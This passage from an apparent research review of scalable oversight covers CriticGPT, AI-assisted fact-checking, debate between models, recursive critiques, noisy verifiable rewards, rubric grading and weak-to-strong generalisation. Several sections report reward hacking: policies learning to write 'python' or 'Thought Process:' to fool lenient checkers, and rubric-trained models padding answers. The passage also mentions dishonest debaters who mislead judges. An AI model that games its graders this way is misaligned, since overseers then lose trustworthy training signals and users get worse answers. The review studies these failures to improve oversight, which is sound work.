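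The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one made from their own description of the bug. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated whether each critique mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contained nitpicks or hallucinated faults, meaning ones the program doesn't have. They also rated its overall quality. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the overall ratings and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that scored highly.

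This is ordinary RLHF applied to critiques instead of answers, except that the contractors already knew about one serious bug. When the researchers left the altered programs out of the training data, the critics did much worse in automated evaluations. The researchers suspect that without a known bug to look for, contractors disagreed too often about which critique was better.

Training on planted bugs has a drawback, because they include only bugs that a programmer could think of and describe. Before OpenAI added the search procedure described below, CriticGPT had learned not to mention many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

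### Trading missed bugs against false alarms

A critique with more comments is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to contain hallucinated faults. CriticGPT's last step is a search that lets developers choose the balance without retraining the model. The program makes the model begin a comment by quoting part of the answer, and samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes the model add another comment to each, and again samples four continuations of each. Four rounds produce 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques. The program returns the one with the highest value of

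$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much an extra comment is worth. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.5, and another has five comments and a score of 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the shorter critique wins by 1.7 to 1.4, and with $\lambda = 0.3$ the longer one wins by 2.4 to 2.1.

McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between finding bugs and raising false alarms would produce the best labels. It probably depends on how common serious bugs are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs have a serious bug. An unaided rater who finds 40 of them and raises no false alarms makes 60 mistakes. A critic finds 80 of the bugs but also alleges a serious fault in 180 of the 900 sound programs. A rater who believes every critique makes 200 mistakes, 20 from missed bugs and 180 from false alarms. A rater who accepts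 all the true reports would have to reject more than 140 of the 180 false ones to do better than working alone.

False alarms do less harm when a rater compares two programs, since false alarms about both may cancel out. Still, McAleese and colleagues evaluated critiques on programs with known bugs, so their main results give little evidence of how a critic affects the labels of sound programs.

### Did CriticGPT help?

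In the main tests, contractors from the same pool judged the critiques without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. On programs with natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had found, the judges preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. On programs with planted bugs, they preferred models' critiques more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than the paid reviewers did.

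Neither comparison is quite fair. A person had already found every natural bug in the test, which favours human reviewers. The planted bugs favour CriticGPT, which had trained on bugs of the same kind. But ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, also caught many more planted bugs than the reviewers, so CriticGPT's training can't fully explain its advantage on them.

OpenAI also tested teams, in which a contractor edited CriticGPT's critique. The contractors often kept or deleted its comments, and less often reworded them or added their own. The teams' critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer hallucinated faults and nitpicks, though still more than critiques by people working alone.

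The contractors therefore acted mainly as a filter. In the file-path example, CriticGPT correctly reported the hole in the `startswith` check, but it also objected that the program opened files only for reading. A programmer can easily see that the second objection is minor. If the objection concerned an unfamiliar library, the programmer might not know whether to delete it. So a critic of this kind mainly reduces ordinary mislabelling. It narrows the knowledge gap only where a rater can confirm a fault once the critic has pointed it out. Nobody tested CriticGPT on errors spread across a long program.

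The competitive programming experiment was closer to RLHF labeling, because contractors had to pick the correct one of two solutions. AI critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation, because they sampled ChatGPT many times to find wrong solutions that could fool people, but sampled only one critique of each solution. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure. A better critic might have helped, but the result is a reason not to assume that finding more bugs makes labels more accurate.

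The researchers also didn't train a policy on labels that people made with CriticGPT's help, because a proper comparison would have been expensive. They assume such training would improve the policy, but acknowledge critics may introduce consistent biases of their own. If a critic objected to every program without error handling, for instance, raters who trusted it would make systematic errors.

### Detecting a fault and explaining it

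In CriticGPT's closest predecessor, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to critique answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries, and that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to critique.

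Saunders and colleagues asked whether a model that can recognize a poor answer can also show a person what is wrong with it. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 flawed answers as flawed, but its critiques identify the flaw in only 50 of those 80. For the other 30, a rater would have to trust the model's verdict without an explanation. This gap matters most when the rater knows less than the model, because the rater then needs the explanation to check the verdict.

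McAleese and colleagues tried to measure the gap by training separate models to recognise programs with planted bugs. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these classifiers was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. The critics could therefore detect some bugs that the classifier missed, so its accuracy wasn't an upper limit on theirs. This doesn't show that critics are better overall, because the researchers chose cases where the classifier had failed.

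### Sending the AI's doubtful cases to people

Another approach uses people only where the AI system is unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. A separate group of people with special training in fact-checking provided the gold labels.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded runs in the wrong format, and took the most common verdict. The confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 24 of 40 remaining runs gave the verdict "accurate", the confidence would be 0.6.

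When confidence was 0.62 or lower, the researchers replaced the AI's verdict with the majority vote of the human raters they had recruited online. This affected 280 sentences, about 15% of the total.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of raters | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with doubtful sentences sent to raters | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

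On the 280 doubtful sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' answers for these sentences instead of the AI's added about 30 correct labels and raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. In a later experiment, raters saw the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. Their majority was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

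The method can't catch the AI's confident mistakes, because people check only the sentences the AI is unsure about. By the study's figures, the AI mislabelled about 236 sentences, and people didn't check about 125 of these. With the help of evidence, people reduced the mistakes in the group they did check from about 111 to 43, so the 125 confident mistakes made up roughly three quarters of those left.

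The 91.3% may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. They also let earlier participants join the final experiment, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Jain and colleagues' experiments address ordinary mislabelling, because the raters could look up the facts. They also address gaps in a rater's knowledge that a short quotation can fill. But each task concerned a single sentence, so the experiments don't show whether the method can find contradictions or omissions in a long answer.

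### Why showing the verdict caused over-reliance

To find out which form of help works best, Jain and colleagues gave nine groups of raters different parts of the AI's output and compared them with a group that had no help. They defined over-reliance as doing worse than raters without help on sentences where the AI's verdict was wrong. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 doubtful sentences.

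| Help shown | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate based on the other two figures in the row and the AI's accuracy. Raters who saw the full explanation did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, leaving a small overall improvement that was not statistically significant.

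An AI's verdict lets the rater agree without working through the evidence. Suppose the AI finds a quotation stating that builders began a museum in 1952 and finished it in 1955, but wrongly calls the sentence "The museum opened in 1952" accurate. A rater who sees only the quotation has to compare the dates and may notice the mistake, while one who also sees an explanation and the word "accurate" may only check that 1952 appears in the source. Jain and colleagues consider this a likely explanation, but they didn't test the evidence separately from the verdict.

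Showing only the AI's verdict did not cause significant over-reliance. Adding the AI's confidence did, even though the figure was low for all these sentences, the raters could read what it meant, and the screens warned that the information might be wrong. In a further experiment, the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Raters without help became better at the sentences the AI got wrong, but those who saw explanations and verdicts still relied on the AI too much.

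The case for showing only evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% had a $p$-value of 0.023 and was the only significant improvement among nine forms of help. If none of the nine had any effect, independent comparisons would still produce at least one difference this large about 19% of the time. The evidence also gave no significant benefit when both groups could earn a bonus.

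### Practised raters no longer benefited

When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters for another round, the raters' individual accuracy at checking facts without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences. Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference on the doubtful sentences, and showing the full explanation with verdicts and confidence made raters significantly less accurate.

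The raters had probably learned to find useful sources for themselves, so the AI's searches saved them effort but turned up little they would have missed. A wrong verdict from the AI could still mislead them, and they now made more correct judgements that it could change. The experiment didn't test this explanation. Better raters may also have stayed while others left.

Sending doubtful sentences to people still worked, giving an overall accuracy of 90.3% even though the raters had no AI help. That is only one percentage point below the best result with evidence, though the two experiments collected different numbers of ratings per sentence. A developer might therefore gain about as much from training raters as from giving them an assistant. If the AI fact-checker improves too, people may be more accurate than the AI on fewer sentences. Either way, the developer would have to retest the arrangement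 from time to time.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Supporters of debate hope that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone will recognise it when an opponent points it out. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model defends its answer without an opponent.

In early studies, whether debate helped depended on what the judge could see. As Elasky and colleagues recount, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges answer questions about a story they could not read. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones in mathematics, programming and logic, and found that debate helped little or not at all when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. Debaters can give a judge new facts by quoting a hidden passage, but a rater in RLHF can usually see the whole answer and needs help evaluating it.

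Elasky and colleagues studied this harder case. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a problem, and another, the critic, chose whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, and no humans served as judges. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from coloured grids.

The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. For each kind of solution, the F1 score is

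$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the solutions of that kind that the judge identified correctly, $FP$ those it wrongly assigned to that kind, and $FN$ those it missed. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because it never recognises a wrong solution.

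Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, but had no significant benefit for the other two. For one of the three pairs that improved, a simpler instruction to the judge reduced the gain from 14 points to 7.

According to Elasky and colleagues, success requires a critic that is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checks the critic's objections. In the three successful pairs, reviews of the transcripts found that the judge had checked the solution itself in at least 91% of the correct verdicts it gave after a debate. In the other two pairs, the judges checked less often when a critic was present, and in one the rate fell from 67–82% under consultancy to 16–31% under debate. These judges mostly summarised what the critic had said.

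Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The critics' advantage may also explain most of the gain. In the successful pairs, the judges' scores after debate were within three percentage points of the critics' scores. A developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly and done about as well. A separate judge is useful mainly if the critic might be dishonest, and the experiment didn't test dishonest critics.

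### Is debate better than a single critique?

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems and reported that debate beat consultancy for five of eight combinations of models and subjects. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 when it saw only the solution, the solution with the proposer's defence, the solution with one critique, or a full debate with rebuttals. Each pair lists the stronger model first and the judge second.

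| Subject and models | Solution only | With a defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic: Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
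| Mathematics: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Rebuttals made little difference. A single critique gave most or all of the benefit with less compute, so in practice the method is close to CriticGPT with a model instead of a human rater.

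Whether debate helps also depends on the baseline. In mathematics, every judge did worse after hearing the proposer's defence (consultancy) than after seeing the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge therefore did better with debate (0.746) than with consultancy (0.682), but no better than with the solution alone (0.750). Debate clearly helped in four of the eight cases when compared with showing the judge only the answer.

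A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, because consultancy pushes judges towards approving everything. Elasky and colleagues replied with accuracy figures. Debate still beat consultancy in the same five cases, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points, but some of the gains were much smaller than in macro-F1. For the larger Qwen pair in mathematics, the improvement was 15.5 points in macro-F1 and only 2.5 in accuracy.

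The same commenter argued that a critic who may agree with the proposer is just part of a more elaborate grading system, and that safety research needs to test debaters who try to win. This objection seems right for a model that has learned to mislead raters. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described came from debaters who were trying to win, and cooperative critics aren't trying to win. Elasky and colleagues agree that their debates weren't adversarial and plan to study how training changes the debates.

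The experiments address mislabelling and part of the knowledge gap, since a strong critic can supply a test case or calculation that a weaker judge can check. Elasky and colleagues suggest that critics might also point out inconsistencies between distant sections of a text, but they haven't tested this. Every judge came from the same family of models as its critic, so the two may have missed the same errors. A human judge might notice some of those errors but be less able to follow the critic's objections.

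### Models that try to settle their disagreement

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have two debating models look for the crux, the particular claim or step behind their disagreement. In each round, a model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. After at most five rounds, a weaker model reads the discussion and answers the question.

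The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions in science and other academic subjects. They kept only questions that exactly one of the two stronger models initially answered correctly. The table averages the results over two pairs of stronger models, two weaker judges and three data sets.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
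| Judge after reading two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge after a collaborative discussion | 62.1% |
| Better of the two stronger models, alone | 64.6% |

Debate did about as well as picking one of the two answers at random. Collaboration beat debate by an average of 21.3 percentage points for one pair of stronger models, but by only 4.3 for the other.

The judge probably did not supervise anything. The stronger models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer on 363 of 365 questions with one pair of models and on all 242 with the other. Accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the stronger models agreed on the right answer. One model in each pair was better on all three data sets, so a developer who knew this could have achieved slightly higher accuracy by skipping the discussion and accepting that model's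 answers.

When the models agreed, the judges sometimes lost useful information. On the hardest data set, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often agreed on the wrong answer, and the judges were right only about 38% of the time, compared with about 57% when they instead read the two models' independent arguments. GPT-4o was especially easy to sway, abandoning a right answer for a wrong one in 36% of its turns across the experiments.

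Jiang and colleagues intend the method for problems the judge can't solve. They assume that the stronger models follow instructions and reason honestly, and concede that a dishonest model could defeat the method. The method also works only when the two models disagree, so it can't catch a mistake they both make, and the experiment excluded questions where this happened. With a stronger judge, the method lost even its advantage over debate, probably because that judge could evaluate the opposing arguments itself.

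### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is easier to judge than the answer, a critique of that critique may be easier still. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with 32 university graduates, most of them full-time data annotators. At the first level, a person read two answers to a multiple-choice question, explained which reasoning was sound, and gave their own answer. At the second level, another person also read two such critiques before answering.

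People did better at each level, but they also had more of other people's work to use. A second-level critique uses two answers and two earlier critiques, so the total effort is about the same as for five separate answers. The researchers therefore compared it with the majority vote of five people who had answered the question independently. Each test had 64 questions.

| Test | One answer | One critique | Critique of critiques | Majority of five answers |
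|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Visual reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service examination | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% |

The second-level critics beat the majority vote on every test, but by only one to six questions out of 64, so most of the improvement over a single answer could have come from asking more people. The advantage was clearest in mathematics, perhaps because a critic can identify a faulty step that most people would get wrong.

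The same people then judged answers and critiques by two versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model, on harder questions in mathematics and English. These questions test the knowledge gap more directly, because the people scored only 44% and 34% when they answered alone. In mathematics, reading the larger model's answers raised their accuracy to 69%, while the model itself scored 63%. Reading its critiques as well raised their accuracy to 70%, but adding a further level of critique lowered it to 66%. That last level lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and subject, so the benefit doesn't keep growing with more critiques.

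The researchers also removed questions that the model always answered correctly or always answered wrongly, because identical answers would give the critics nothing to compare. As a result, the experiment can't show whether people would notice the mistake when a model always gives the same wrong answer. That case is especially serious for oversight, since the model's critiques will probably support the wrong answer.

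When models judged the answers instead of people, extra levels of critique mostly failed to improve on the first answers. Wen, Lou and colleagues examined a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 in more detail. When it compared two right answers, its own answer was right 98.4% of the time. This fell to 55.5% when one of the two was wrong, and to 1.1% when both were. A second and third level of critique did little better, because the model nearly always accepted an answer that the earlier critiques agreed on.

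## Can training rely less on the rater's judgement?

Raters can give the wrong label however much help they get, so developers also look for training signals that depend less on a rater's opinion of an answer.

### Rewards from tests and answer keys

A verifiable reward comes from a program. For a maths question, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with a key. For a coding task, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 otherwise, however confident or tidy the answer looks.

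Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in such rewards. In a widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation, the model writes several answers to each question, and training compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one has an $A_i$ of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal, so every $A_i$ is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

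But if a weak test accepts one of those eight wrong answers, that answer gets 2.65, a stronger push than the right answers got on the easier question. False acceptances are therefore especially harmful on questions the model can't yet solve.

A checker can accept wrong answers, at a rate $\rho^+$, or reject right ones, at a rate $\rho^-$. If the errors are otherwise random, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers falls from 1 to

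$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

When both error rates equal $e$, $J$ is $1-2e$, the factor by which random label errors shrink a rater's preference. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so $J$ was about 0.90. An AI checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so $J$ was about 0.50.

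Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers because of their format, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four set-ups of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) also reports that rules tend to reject valid answers and AI judges tend to credit wrong ones.

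Tests can catch some errors that are spread across an answer, such as the drone program's mismatched units. But they cover only what the test writer thought of, so a program with no battery check could still pass.

### Errors in keys and tests written by experts

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says the corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. A flawed problem can still have the right answer in its key, so the share of wrong keys may be lower.

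The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified tests how well models fix real software problems. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem in the audit.

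The auditors found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems they checked (59.4%). Those 82 are 16.4% of the full 500, and nobody audited the other 362. In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working solution with a different function name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

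Auditing the problems that a model fails is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but not tests that are too lenient. If a test accepts wrong code, the problem looks solved and never enters the audit. Gupta and Joshi report checking for lenient tests more directly, using an automated attacker to look for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed. It found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled.

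OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

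A lot of expert time went into getting these benchmarks right. Answer keys and tests that developers produce in bulk for training may well contain more errors.

### Which wrong rewards do the most harm?

As with raters' labels, the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, training with correct rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH-500 from 4.8% to 75.9%. When the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, the model still reached 72.0%. But a Llama model of about the same size collapsed with only 30% flipped.

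In another experiment, on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". Training taught the policy to use the word, and only 0.6% of its answers were right, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it. This kind of systematic error does great damage if the policy produces the trigger often enough for training to reward it.

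The evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. One Qwen math model improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 when researchers trained it with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had seen the test before. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the rewards were right.

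### Grading with principles and rubrics

Most answers can't be checked against a key, so developers have AI models grade them against written criteria. Constitutional AI, an early method from 2022, uses one fixed list of principles for every task. Newer methods use a separate rubric for each prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual scoring method, in which each criterion has a weight, negative if it describes a fault. An answer gets credit equal to the size of the weight for each merit it has and each fault it avoids, and the reward is its share of the total possible credit.

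Suppose a user asks about a sprained ankle. The rubric gives 5 points for saying when to see a doctor, 3 for explaining how to rest the ankle, and −2 for recommending an unsafe dose of painkillers. An answer that says only when to see a doctor and avoids the unsafe dose earns 7 of 10 points, or 0.7. Adding a paragraph about rest raises this to 1.0, even if the paragraph also wrongly claims that a sprain can't hide a broken bone, because no criterion covers that mistake.

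A rubric can help catch omissions because it lists in advance what the answer should contain. But its writers have to anticipate what matters, and the grading model has tendencies from its own training, which may have used raters' labels.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more advanced models re-graded the answers. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three models rejected.

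| Subject and grader | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | 39% | 65% |
| Science, weak grader | 63% | 75% |
| Medicine, stronger grader | 15–21% throughout | no upward trend |
| Science, stronger grader | 19–28% throughout | no upward trend |

With the weak grader, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The graders made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that weren't in the answer, or accepted a passage on the right topic that didn't make the required point. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

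Using a stronger grader didn't fix the flaws in the rubrics. The three advanced models compared medical answers from the original model and the model trained with the stronger grader. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

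Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this by rewarding content much more than they penalised faults. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should include. The researchers didn't test this explanation by changing the weights, and they ran each set-up only once. The three re-graders were also models, so they may have missed some mistakes or rated long answers lower than a doctor would.

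*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a fixed template earns reward less reliably. This may make criteria harder to game, but it doesn't penalise a false claim that no criterion mentions.

Some AI graders make cruder mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe graders that approved an answer consisting of a single colon. In one training run, 94% of the policy's answers became the words "Thought Process:" because the grader tended to accept them.

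### When the grader makes the same mistakes

An AI grader can't correct an error it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

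Suppose a policy gets 200 questions wrong, and a grader without an answer key would get 100 of those wrong too. If both give the same wrong answer to 60 of those 100, the grader approves those 60 answers and training reinforces them. Kim and colleagues found the same grading problem when they used one model's answers as the key for scoring others. The scores were too high for models less accurate than the grader, especially models from the same provider.

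Using several graders helps less than it seems. If $k$ graders have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their votes are worth roughly

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have predicted less than one such item in the whole test. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, worth about 3.5 independent ones, and a stronger dependence among the most accurate judges they tested.

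Choosing a different type of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for grading and found that both kinds made errors in the same places. The study included only two of the specialised models, and its results don't establish whether the overlap came from shared training, literal reading of the criteria or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the labels.

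A model can even grade itself by using its most common answer to a question as the answer key. This works surprisingly well at first. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, only 37% of these keys were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers that don't match a wrong key still correctly earn nothing. If all ten attempts at a question are wrong and only one matches the key, the other nine are graded correctly.

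This protection disappears as training makes the model more consistent, because more attempts repeat the same wrong answer. In another run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. In one study, adding correct labels for a fifth of the problems prevented such a collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were picked at random.

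### Can a strong model ignore its supervisor's mistakes?

Weak-to-strong generalisation uses imperfect labels and relies on the trained model not to copy the errors in them. Researchers study it with a small model in the role of the human rater. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual steps. Researchers train the small model on correct labels, have it label new examples, and train a larger model on those labels. They also train a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

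$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that copied every mistake would also score 60%, for a PGR of 0.

A student model can become more accurate than its supervisor because the two have different knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that reaches 75% after learning from a supervisor with 70%. The supervisor's labels teach the student some of what it lacked, and the student keeps some knowledge that the supervisor never had.

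The idea comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level student trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the gap. Adding a loss term that rewards the student's confidence in its own predictions improved results on most of the language tasks.

The result was much worse for reward modelling, the task that matters for RLHF. Leike, who worked on the project, says the students barely outperformed their supervisors on this task. He sees this as some evidence that RLHF won't scale to models that know more than their raters, though he warns that people differ from small models.

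*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) explains that a student inherits the supervisor's errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. A supervisor that is right 85% of the time but errs whenever the wrong answer sounds confident may therefore be a worse teacher than one that is right 80% of the time and errs at random, because a language model can easily learn to prefer a confident tone. Raters' preference for length, references and agreement is probably just as easy to learn.

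*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses supervisors and data with systematic biases of this sort. It proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. That should help if the student is unsure about the biased examples, but a student that has learned the bias thoroughly will be confident about them too.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead try to remove the supervisor's mistakes before training. They train a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether each label is right, then keep only the most trusted labels. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

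| Supervisor and student | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

The trusted labels worked almost as well as correct ones. The table also shows that PGR can be high even when training adds little. Because the OLMo supervisor scored 43.1%, the student trained on random weak labels has a PGR of 0.83, but it would have had a PGR of 0.81 before any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring from the student's own starting point, which gives 12% for random weak labels and 96% for trusted ones.

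It isn't clear how to apply this method to human raters, because nobody can read a person's internal activity the way they can read a model's. The method also needs correct labels from a related task to build the filter. The filter worked on new questions in the same format, but became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compares the results of two human researchers and nine AI agents on preferences between chatbot answers. The researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, then spent five days looking for better methods and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming.

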